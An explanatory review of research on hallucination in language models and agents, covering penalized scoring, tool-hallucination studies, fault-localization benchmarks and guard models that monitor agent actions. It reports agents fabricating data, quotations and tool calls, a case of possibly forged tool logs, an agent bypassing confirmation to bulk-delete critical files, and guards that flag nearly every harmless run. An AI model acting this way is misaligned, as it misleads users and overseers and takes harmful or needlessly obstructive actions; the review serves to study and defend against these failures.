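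The proposed remedy is to write a confidence target t into each question and penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). With confidence p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 80% confidence has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one with 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The journal version gives this penalty as 3, but the earlier 2025 preprint gives 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) At t = 0, the rule is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

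School exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that one model can do well at every threshold, and to build this into the main benchmarks instead of adding another specialised test. The peer-reviewed version, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tried it out on four models with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. As a simple remedy for hallucination, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Without any stated penalty, the results were as follows. (The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores and may be off by a point.)

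| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it for all four models. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the check improved every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 with no retraining, so it could adjust somewhat to the penalty, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

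The experiment shows which remedy a given score would favour. Nobody retrained a model on the new scores, so the claim that better grading would lead to models that hallucinate less is still a prediction. It seems reasonable, because developers choose data and methods by their effect on benchmark scores.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

Some companies have begun to score models this way. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, removed the right-or-wrong knowledge test MMLU-Pro from its main index and added its own AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

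Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and does not penalize abstentions. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 at the start of November.

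The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right. The lowest rate was 17% in April 2026, and by November Gemini 4 Argon had 4%. A low rate does not mean that a model answers many questions correctly, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined most of the questions, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

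Right and wrong answers have to be considered together, and both can be calculated from the published scores for two of the leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or about two thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Carbon would score about 45 points per hundred questions and Fable about 2. The problem that Kalai and colleagues described in 2025 therefore persists among the strongest models of late 2026, where the model ranked first for accuracy usually guesses when it doesn't know.

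### Abstention when the model can act

An agent can look things up, which removes many of the knowledge gaps that a quiz exposes, but pass-or-fail tests still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, an agent scores better on such a test by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know.

The scoring rule also applies to agents, with the penalty set by the harm a mistake would do. If a wrong payment does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should pay only when it is more than 99% sure. But an agent can usually do better than guess or abstain by checking or asking first, and much of the value of knowing its own uncertainty lies in knowing when to do so. Suppose an agent is 90% sure, a correct action earns 1 point, and an error loses 9. Acting is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average, the same as abstaining. If a database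 query reveals the correct action and deducts 0.1 points, running it first raises the expected score to 0.9.

Scoring an abstention at zero also assumes that stopping does no harm. That is true of a quiz question, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. The agent therefore has to detect its uncertainty before the first step it can't undo.

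Some agent benchmarks now penalize hallucinations. The current version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, as Artificial Analysis runs it, checks agent-drafted legal documents against the source files and gives no credit for a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. An agent therefore scores better by leaving a doubtful claim out of otherwise good work. On a task it would fail anyway, guessing carries no penalty, because an empty document also gets zero.

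### Does training for reasoning make agents invent tools?

Developers often train agents to reason at length before they act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes agents more likely to invent tools or misuse irrelevant ones. Their benchmark has 296 tools, each with requests that a model can fulfil only with that tool. In one test the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The only correct response in both tests is to say that it can't do the task. Another language model judges the replies.

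In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns the most reward. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. They then tried two remedies on the reasoning version: a prompt instruction not to use tools it had not been given, and preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

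| Version of the model | Hallucinates, no tool | Hallucinates, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version with instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

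Hallucination also rose when the team trained the model only on school mathematics, without tools. It rose again when a model learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen model's rate without tools went from 34.8% to 74.3%. Its score on a standard test of following instructions fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8, so the increase was not just a result of the model getting worse at following instructions.

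Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning itself is the factor most closely associated with the increase. The comparison in the table only partly supports this, because the reasoning version also learned far more about using tools, as its reward shows. Some of the extra hallucination may come from a stronger habit of calling tools. Another possible explanation, consistent with the argument about grading, is that every problem in the mathematics set has an answer, so the training never rewarded the model for declining.

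The effect also varies greatly in size. In Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, switching on the reasoning mode raised the rate without tools only from 5.1% to 8.8%. OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* found the opposite pattern on factual questions, where the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The tool study therefore gives good evidence that some common training methods make small models invent tools, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in general or the frontier models of 2026.

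The test without tools has a weakness too. Its requests name the missing tool, as in "Please use the get_restaurant_address tool", so the user implies the tool exists. In a real system, a call to a missing function would normally return an error. An invented result is more dangerous because a user can mistake it for a real one.

### Training that rewards an honest "I can't"

Preference training was the more effective of the study's two remedies, but it erased about half of the model's gain in task reward, and the model still hallucinated more than the original. The training pairs did guard against excessive caution, because when the right tool was available, the preferred reply used it and the rejected one refused. Yin and colleagues describe the loss of utility as unavoidable, which is too strong a conclusion from testing two remedies on one small model. They also list other methods that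 they did not test.

Developers could also use the scoring rule as a reward in training, but an agent that succeeds at 30% of its tasks would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points per task by attempting them all at t = 0.75, and zero by declining them all. Unless it can already tell easy tasks from hard ones, it will learn to decline everything. Developers could start with a low penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

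Honest reports of failure are a related aim, and the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports suggest that they are hard to train.

All these methods need some measure of confidence, which is hard to elicit. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model need not state a number. A tester can vary the confidence threshold and check whether the model abstains when it should, which they call behavioural calibration. They also argue that recognising when it can't answer can be easier for a model than answering correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a model with no Māori, which can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But the four models that scored below zero at the higher penalties failed this kind of test. Comparing two answers worked better, and an agent can do something similar by drafting two plans before it carries out either.

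Users may also dislike a system that keeps declining to answer. How many right answers they lose depends on the method. With the consistency check, Gemini 3 Pro gave ten fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. A pharmacist would accept that trade, but a student revising for an exam might not. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a chatbot has to infer the stakes. This is less of a problem for agents, because the company that deploys one can set the threshold for each type of action.

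Several theorists have argued that hallucination is inevitable, but some of these results depend on an unusual definition. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the framework Kalai and Vempala introduced in 2024 defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct new theorem. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for a calibrated model that has only been pretrained. A program never hallucinates if it answers only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

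That program is also nearly useless as a general assistant. Other theoretical work they cite finds a similar trade-off, in which a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or be unable to produce some valid ones. An agent with a narrow job can still be useful without many of those valid outputs. For example, an agent that handles refunds can look up each order and refer the case to a person if it cannot find the order.

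## Finding the step at which an agent hallucinates: AgentHallu

An agent that makes a false statement early in a run can base every later search, calculation and tool call on that statement. In a chatbot's reply, a false date is a single error that a reader can correct by looking it up.

One agent, for instance, had to find out who published an academic paper. It understood the question, but in its first step it guessed "Elsevier" and wrote the guess into its plan. The guess biased the searches that followed, and at step 4 the agent wrongly answered "Elsevier". The open model Qwen3-32B, when given this run to diagnose, attributed the error to step 4 on the grounds that no search had confirmed Elsevier, while human annotators attributed it to step 1.

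Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, collected 693 runs to test whether language models can find the step responsible for a wrong answer. They define that step by a thought experiment. Suppose a run ends in the wrong result. For each step t, replace that step with a correct one and let the agent continue from there, which gives a new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ with the result y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾). The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction leads to the right result:

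t* = min { t : y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y_correct }.

The definition needs the word "earliest" because the last step always qualifies, since replacing a wrong final answer with the right one repairs any run. A check at step 4 of the Elsevier run could have kept the unsupported answer from the user, but the agent would have had to go back to step 1 and search without the guess to find the real publisher.

AgentHallu's definition covers only runs with a wrong final result, so a run does not count as a hallucination if the agent acts on a false belief but still reaches the right answer. In the published procedure, annotators read the run and trace the error back to the step where the hallucination occurred, rather than rerunning the agent.

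### Five places where an error can start

Liu and colleagues derived five categories, with 14 subcategories, from a pilot set of 140 runs:

- **Planning.** The agent builds an invented fact or a wrong subgoal into its plan, as in the Elsevier run.
- **Retrieval.** The agent searches for the wrong thing, finds false material or summarises it wrongly. One agent relied on a search snippet which claimed that Sweden won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics. It didn't check the official medal table, and Sweden had won six.
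- **Reasoning.** The agent has the right information but draws a wrong conclusion. One agent correctly calculated the eighth term of a sequence as about 0.3888, which is 243/625, and then gave 19424/49905 as its answer.
- **Human interaction.** The agent accepts a false statement from a user. One agent had to identify a bird, and its searches turned up only the word "penguin". At step 8 the user told it that the bird was a king penguin, and the agent repeated this in its final answer at step 10. The bird was a rockhopper penguin.
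- **Tool use.** The agent omits a necessary call, makes an unnecessary one, passes wrong arguments or makes simultaneous calls that conflict. One agent called a function to release a brake pedal, although neither its plan nor the task required this.

This is a broad use of the word "hallucination". The snippet about Sweden and the user's remark about the penguin each gave the agent some support for its false statement, and an unnecessary call to a brake function isn't a statement. AgentHallu therefore tests fault-finding in general, including hallucination in the narrower sense.

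The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning et al., 2025) instead classifies errors by what the agent was doing at the time: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication with other agents. Its reasoning category includes most of what AgentHallu calls planning, and its execution category includes tool use. Its memorization and communication categories have no counterpart in AgentHallu, and both matter in practice. An agent that saves a false statement to long-term memory can use it in a different task weeks later, and the trace of that task will not show how the error arose.

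### How often models name the right step

To build the benchmark, Liu and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on questions from existing test sets. The questions cover world knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. The researchers discarded runs that ended without an answer, runs of only one or two steps, and runs on which four language models agreed about the diagnosis. Of the 693 runs that remained, 443 had a wrong answer and 250 a right one. The runs average 7.6 steps, and the longest has 43.

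Ten annotators with graduate-level training labelled the runs. They had the correct answers, worked solutions drafted by two language models, and a model's suggestions about which step was responsible. Before discussing their differences, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was wrong, but only 77.9% on which step was responsible.

Thirteen models then read each run and judged whether its answer was wrong and, if so, which step was responsible. The table shows the share of wrong runs in which each of three leading models chose the same step as the annotators.

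| Where the error started | Runs | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | 9.6% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | 82 | 8.8% | 26.8% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Reasoning | 118 | 10.3% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% |
| Human interaction | 73 | 7.4% | 39.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% |
| Tool use | 103 | 7.2% | 4.9% | 14.6% | 19.4% |
| All | 443 | 8.7% | 32.7% | 41.1% | 33.4% |

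Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, with 41.1%. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely better than guessing. On tool use, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, and GPT-5 did worse than chance. (The abstract presents 11.6% as if it were the best model's score.) Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge of tool use must track the environment's state, which is harder than spotting a false sentence. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the run with the brake pedal as correct, where the unnecessary call looked much like the necessary ones around it.

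Even the simpler task of detecting whether a run had gone wrong was difficult. GPT-5 did best, classifying 70.6% of runs correctly, but labeling every run as having gone wrong would have been correct for 63.9% of them.

Models often blame the step where an error becomes visible. In the published examples about Elsevier, Sweden and the penguin, a model recognised that the answer was wrong but blamed the step that stated it. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time, and stopping at the first error it reported, raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini's score on complete runs, but more than tripled the amount of text it had to process. Across the three models tested for the effect of run length, average accuracy fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. Part of that decline occurs because a longer run has more steps to choose from.

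These figures probably understate how well models would do on ordinary runs, because the researchers removed the cases on which four models agreed. The newest model tested also dates from September 2025. But the gap between reasoning errors and tool errors seems too wide to come from this selection alone, and it matters because tool errors are the ones that can do damage outside the conversation.

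### Correct data that the agent corrupts

An agent can search correctly, receive correct data and still give the user a wrong table, because the model retypes the data. Hoang calls this structured hallucination and measured it in a commercial AI travel agent (*Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, ICML 2026 workshop). The study ran 50 queries under each of four conditions, for a total of 200 trials. In each trial, the model received a list of flights from a real search and a fixed instruction to present it.

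In three of the conditions, the model wrote out the list itself, either as a text table, as JSON, or in a format that the model provider's software enforced. Between 11% and 13% of the cells were wrong in each of these conditions. The model changed times, shortened names and left out rows, and no error message appeared. Enforcing the format did not make the contents more accurate on average, but it helped the model get through the longest lists. In the fourth condition, the software sent the search results directly to the user's screen, alongside the model's text. This made every cell correct by construction, and the result arrived 3.8 times faster than the text table.

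*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) extended the comparison to whole conversations. In 24 scripted dialogues, a user searched for flights and then narrowed the results with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, the model filtered the flights and rewrote the table on each turn. In the other, the software stored the flights, the model translated each request into filter settings, and ordinary code applied them. The model's tables were fully correct on 45.7% of 339 turns, while the code's were correct on 92.3%.

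The model's errors depended mostly on the length of the table. When Hoang gave it only the first 5 rows of the same search results, it answered correctly in 83% of runs. This fell to 44% with 25 rows and 6% with 100. The code version was right every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, made no errors with up to 25 rows but was right half the time with 198.

In one dialogue, the model should have shown 74 flights but showed only 55. The user then asked for the afternoon departures, and the model showed 45 when there were 11. It had worked from its own incomplete table and also applied the filter wrongly. When the answer in one turn was wrong, the next was also wrong 71.9% of the time, compared with 31.4% after a correct answer. This is the same pattern as in the Elsevier run, except that the false premise here is a table with missing rows.

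The model invented data outright for a different reason. In one early run, the search never happened, so the model had no flights to show. It made up two, with prices, and kept filtering them for five more turns. The agent's instructions had in effect taught it to do this. After Hoang corrected the instructions, the model still invented a row or two when it had received no data, and it still cut long tables short.

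Several features of the study favour the code version. Hoang works for AwardWise, the company that runs the product, and all the data concern flights. The scoring counts a table as wrong if one row is missing, and with partial credit the gap shrinks to 98.2% against 82.7%. The correct answers also came from the same filter code that the code version uses, so a fault in that code would have counted only against the model. These features don't plausibly explain a fall from 83% to 6% when only the number of rows changes.

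### Comparing the answer with the tool results

Software can check an agent's statements against the results its tools returned. This would have exposed the invented flights in Hoang's early run, because their numbers appeared nowhere in the data. But 96 of the 99 wrong tables Hoang examined from the size tests contained only real rows, so a check that each row exists would have passed them.

Counting the listed flights can catch omissions, as in some of Hoang's runs, where the model's output gave a total of 12 flights but listed 11. A line of code can detect that mismatch, but a count misses an altered flight number, such as BR68 in place of BR62. To catch every kind of error, the software would have to work out the correct table itself, and it could then show the user that table instead of the model's.

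The comparison also needs a trustworthy record of which tools ran. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to extract values from technical datasheets. With a Qwen model, the agent gave correct values but invented the quotations it cited for them. It had never opened a document, because the required answer format blocked the symbol that begins a tool call. The values passed a check, and only the log of tool calls revealed the problem. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) discusses a method for cases where an agent could forge such a log, in which tools issue a signed receipt for each call.

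A clear error message may be enough to stop agents from calling tools that don't exist. In *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic on BFCL Multi-Turn*, a one-line structured reply reduced Qwen3 models' calls to such tools from 14 in 973 to none in 945. The reply worked even when it didn't list the tools that do exist.

### Letting code present the data

Sending results straight from the tool to the screen prevents corruption rather than detecting it, but it doesn't stop the model from sending the tool a wrong request. Of the 26 turns on which Hoang's code version failed, 22 failed because the model chose the wrong filter settings. The user then sees real flights that don't match what they asked for. This error is easier to notice than a missing row.

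The method cost about $0.012 per correct answer at any table size, while the version that rewrote the table cost $2.53 per correct answer beyond 100 rows. The second figure is based on a single correct turn, so only its order of magnitude is informative. The method works for tables, prices and records, but recommendations and summaries still have to come from the model, so they need some other check.

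### Self-checks and second opinions

A model can check itself by answering twice and comparing the answers, as in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues on factual questions. This works because guesses tend to vary between attempts. In the middle of a run, though, both attempts may agree because they start from the same false premise. For example, two summaries of Hoang's shortened table could match and both lack 19 flights. A self-check is therefore more useful if the model repeats the work from the original data, without access to its earlier conclusions.

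Liu and colleagues also found small gains from switching on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode. Its score for recognising wrong runs (F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms) rose from 51.8 to 58.6, and its accuracy in naming the step where the agent hallucinated rose from 21.2% to 23.5%. They attribute the gains to better self-verification. But the model was judging other agents' runs, so the result is little evidence of how well it would catch its own mistakes.

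A second model has different knowledge and did not make the plan it is checking. In AgentHallu, 2025 models were fairly good at finding reasoning errors but poor at finding tool-use errors. A second model is also not independent of the first if both read the same misleading text. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools worked correctly but printed incomplete descriptions of their results. For example, the text might omit that the tool had capped the number of results. An agent that reads a capped list as complete will draw false conclusions, and a verifier given the same text has no evidence that they are false. In one test, verifiers accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90, then rejected them every time after Jeffries added the missing details to the tool's output.

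That result comes from one system and one type of fault, but the remedy takes unusually little effort. Before adopting a stronger verifier, a developer can check whether each tool's output includes what it searched, what it left out and where it stopped.

### Checking answers against expert rules: RvLLM

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, check a model's answers against rules written by experts. One rule comes from Singapore's railway regulations, which forbid chewing gum on railway premises:

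InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x).

Each term has a description in ordinary language, such as "a person x is in some part of railway premises". A language model reads the text and decides which terms are true of which people. If the text describes a man called Alex chewing gum on a train, both InRailway(Alex) and ChewGum(Alex) are true. But the rule implies that ChewGum(Alex) is false, so a small logic program reports a contradiction.

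RvLLM can also derive a new statement and question the model about it. GPT-4.1 nano claimed that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. An algebraic rule says that if x > y and z > 0, then xz > yz. With z = 10, the model's claim implies that 151.2 is greater than 152. RvLLM asked the model whether this was so, the model said no, and the contradiction exposed the original error. The logic program never had to compare the numbers itself. (For this particular task a calculator would be simpler and more reliable, so the example matters mainly as a demonstration.)

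The largest test used 304 short scenarios, 280 that violated the railway regulations and 24 that did not. A researcher spent three days turning 31 of the 53 regulations into rules. The combined system raised an alarm if either the model or RvLLM found a violation, so adding RvLLM could not reduce detections or false alarms. Detection rose for all 13 models, by between 15.7 and 50.2 percentage points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 37.0% to 87.2%, but the false alarm rate also rose from zero to 17.4%. That is only about four of the 24 harmless scenarios, so a company with mostly harmless traffic would need a far larger sample to rely on this figure.

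Zhang and colleagues also tested RvLLM on 40 school-level problems about inequalities, with rules for three common mistakes. Twelve models produced 144 wrong solutions in total. According to the published counts, 61 of the errors fell under one of the rules, and RvLLM found 45 of those when DeepSeek-V3 read the solutions. That is about three quarters of the errors its rules covered, but less than a third of all wrong solutions. When the weaker Qwen 2.5 (32B) read them, RvLLM found only 23.

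The logic program applies its rules without error, but it depends on a language model to supply the facts. If the model misses the gum, the rule isn't applied, and if it reports gum that isn't there, RvLLM raises a false alarm. In a separate test on comparing numbers, Qwen 2.5 (7B) produced no usable readings for 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language for writing rules is also limited. Rules about an agent's actions can avoid much of the reading problem, because a tool call already gives the function name and arguments in a form a program can check.

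## Guard models that judge each action

A program can easily read a tool call, but the call alone often doesn't show whether a company's policy allows it. For example, a hospital's policy might say in ordinary English that administrative staff may not see laboratory results. A guard model uses a language model to judge whether the policy allows a particular user's database query.

### From a written policy to checking code

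Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, built a guard that is itself an agent. The operator gives it the policy in words and a description of the agent it protects. For each task it also receives the user's request and the protected agent's log. When an administrator asks a hospital agent for a patient's lab results, the check runs as follows:

1. GuardAgent searches its memory for the most similar past cases and adds them to the prompt as examples.
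2. A language model writes a plan. It picks out the roles the policy mentions, finds the databases that administrators may use, lists the databases that appear in the agent's log, and compares the two lists.
3. The model turns the plan into Python code. Its instructions limit it to functions from a toolbox, because otherwise it tends to invent functions.
4. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the code. The lab database is not on the administrator's list, so the code returns a denial and names the database. If the code crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times.

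Only GuardAgent's last step, running the Python code, is deterministic, although Xiang and colleagues say that the system follows the policy deterministically. A model writes new code for each case, and if it copies the wrong databases into a list, the check can give the wrong result even though Python runs the code correctly.

GuardAgent checks the hospital agent's log after the query has run and the log contains the final answer, so it can only withhold the result. That may be enough to protect confidential data, but it would be too late to stop a deletion. GuardAgent was also tested with a web agent, whose log contains the next proposed click or entry, so GuardAgent can deny the action before it happens.

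### Two simpler designs

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is a classifier. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes the original as a version of Llama 2 tuned to label prompts and replies against a list of hazards. Such lists include categories like violent crime and child exploitation. A request for lab results fits none of these, so the list gives the classifier no basis for flagging it, whoever is asking. Llama Guard 4 can judge a whole agent run if someone puts the transcript into a single message, as *RePolicy* (2026) did, but it still checks for the hazards on its own list.

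NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, also from 2023, is a toolkit for writing flows, which are sequences of steps that the software runs around the main model. One step can be a prompted judge, in which the software gives a general language model the company's policy and either the user's message or the draft reply, and asks whether to block that message or reply. The flow determines what happens next, such as sending a standard refusal. The developer controls the order of the steps, but the judge's answer still comes from a language model.

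### How well GuardAgent worked

Xiang and colleagues built two benchmarks. The first has 316 questions about intensive-care patients, each from a physician, a nurse or an administrator, and 162 of them need data that the role may not see. The second has 200 web tasks with user profiles and six rules, such as that a user without a driving licence may not rent a car. Half of these tasks break a rule. (The shares of wrong denials follow from the published precision and recall.)

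| Guard | Hospital: violations caught | Hospital: wrong denials | Web: violations caught | Web: wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4 as prompted judge | 100% | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| GuardAgent with GPT-4 | 98% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as prompted judge | 97% | 0% | 63% | 2% |
| GuardAgent with Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 0% | 94% | 8% |

Generating code helped GuardAgent a lot on the web tasks but only a little on the hospital questions, though it made the hospital explanations more accurate. GuardAgent named all the forbidden data in 98% of the violations, compared with 68% for GPT-4 prompted as a judge. In one case, a nurse's question required the medication and diagnosis databases, and the GPT-4 judge wrongly added the diagnosis database to the list of those nurses could access. Without the toolbox and the examples, GuardAgent's accuracy on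 the hospital questions fell from 98.7% to 90.8%.

The researchers also tried putting the rules into the agent's own prompt. With GPT-4, the hospital agent then refused 91% of the forbidden requests but answered only 3% of the permitted ones correctly. They report that GuardAgent, by contrast, left performance on permitted tasks at 100% in every setting, but their other figures show that it denied 8 of the 100 permitted web actions with Llama 3.3 and 14 with Llama 3.1.

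A more basic limitation is that both benchmarks contain only tasks the protected agent had performed correctly. Requests violate the rules because of who makes them, so GuardAgent never had to catch a mistake by the agent. None of the rules depends on what happened earlier in a run. The six web rules compare a task with a few fields in a profile, and a programmer could write those checks once by hand.

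### Guards trained on agent runs

Newer guard models are trained on recorded agent runs as well as messages. *AgentDoG* (2026) attributes the poor results of older guards partly to the lack of such runs in their training data. One of its guards, with only four billion parameters, had an F1 score of 92.7% on R-Judge, a benchmark of recorded runs, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.2 and 95.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

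Other guards judge a single call before it runs. Mou, Xue and colleagues, in *ToolSafe*, used reinforcement learning to train one called TS-Guard. When the guard in *StepGuard* (2026) blocks a call, the agent receives a message asking it to reconsider, so it can look for another way to finish the task. *UniGuard* (2026) describes PolicyGuardBench, one of the tests for guards that take a company's own rules. It pairs each run with a written policy, and the guard must decide whether the run breaks that policy.

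Guard developers' own results are impressive but hard to generalise. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that existing guards averaged 39% accuracy on runs where an agent operates a computer, while guards trained for this task reached 82%. But the training data and the test runs both came from one agent, OpenClaw.

### Independent tests in 2026

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 general models with 7 specialised guards, including commercial ones. They took runs in which an agent had called its tools correctly, then changed one step in each to introduce a fault and cut the run off there. The faults fall into 12 categories, from leaked passwords to invented argument values, with about 90 runs in each. The table shows five results from the test in which a model only had to classify each run as safe or unsafe.

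| Guard | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (8B) | 14% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 61% |
| Google Cloud's guard | 91% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 83% |

(The published averages for faulty runs differ from these because they also include the harmless runs. The table averages the 12 fault categories alone.)

A guard that flagged runs at random would have the same figure in both columns, and here the two differ by only 9 to 18 points. GPT-5 mini catches nearly all the unsafe runs because it flags nearly every run, including safe ones. On this yes-or-no question, only gpt-oss-120b is clearly ahead of Llama Guard, although Chen and colleagues conclude that general models consistently do better than specialised guards.

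The wording of the question can greatly affect a guard's accuracy. When Qwen3-14B had to choose from a list of risk types instead of answering yes or no, its false alarm rate fell from 86% to 16%, while detection fell only from 88% to 83%. Gemini 3 Flash hardly improved. Benchmark scores correlated with skill at reading structured data such as JSON, but had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks. Some of the faults the benchmark tests for are mild, such as a tool description that lacks a data type, so a guard that misses them is not necessarily bad.

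*ASEval* (2026) tested guards on runs where an attack had led to harm. Qwen3Guard caught 3% to 18% of these runs and raised false alarms in 3% to 5% of harmless conversations. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 6% of the harmful runs.

Neither test measures delay, the number of steps between the first harmful action and its detection. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures it for coding agents, using synthetic runs modelled on 127 incident patterns. Its final test had 108 runs in which the agent does something harmful at a known step, and 108 in which it does the same task properly. The monitor saw proposed actions one at a time, before they ran. A prompted judge, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 95% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms in 6% of the clean ones. Its median delay was zero, and 89% of its detections came within three steps of the first harmful action. The judge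 was slower with subtle changes to access permissions, where 72% of its detections came within three steps.

Monitors did much worse on timing in a test where danger builds up gradually. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 general models on 1,139 hazardous runs. In one run, a warning shows that some files are critical, and the agent later bypasses confirmation and deletes them in bulk. A monitor should step in between the warning and the deletion and name the type of risk. The best model, GPT-4o, both stepped in at the right time and named the risk in 41% of runs. On average, the models interrupted too early in 47% of runs and too late in fewer than 1%.

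The two results are compatible because the harm in StepShield begins at one definite step, whereas a monitor in PASTABench has to judge when an ordinary task has become dangerous. Neither study tested a guard model trained for agents, and models wrote all the runs, which probably makes them tidier than real logs. The evidence for good timing is therefore limited to one kind of judge and fairly clear violations.

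### What a 2% false alarm rate does to a long run

Suppose a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls and its errors are independent. It would then interrupt about 45% of runs of 30 harmless calls (1 − 0.98³⁰). To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.17%, or one in 585 calls.

The share of runs interrupted depends heavily on whether false alarms are independent. If they all fell in the same few runs, the guard would interrupt only 2% of runs, and if no run had more than one, it would interrupt 60%. Some clustering is likely. Sun and colleagues found that smaller models often stop an agent at words such as "payment" even when the transaction is in order, so a company whose agent makes payments all day could see far more interruptions than the average suggests.

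Published rates can also be compared only if they use the same unit. The StepShield judge's 6% is per run, and runs in that dataset average about 13 steps. At the same rate per step, the judge would interrupt about 13% of clean 30-step runs.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of runs are harmful, 60% of their judge's alerts are correct. If only 1% are harmful, the same calculation gives about 15%. A person who has to review every alert may well start approving the flagged actions without much thought.

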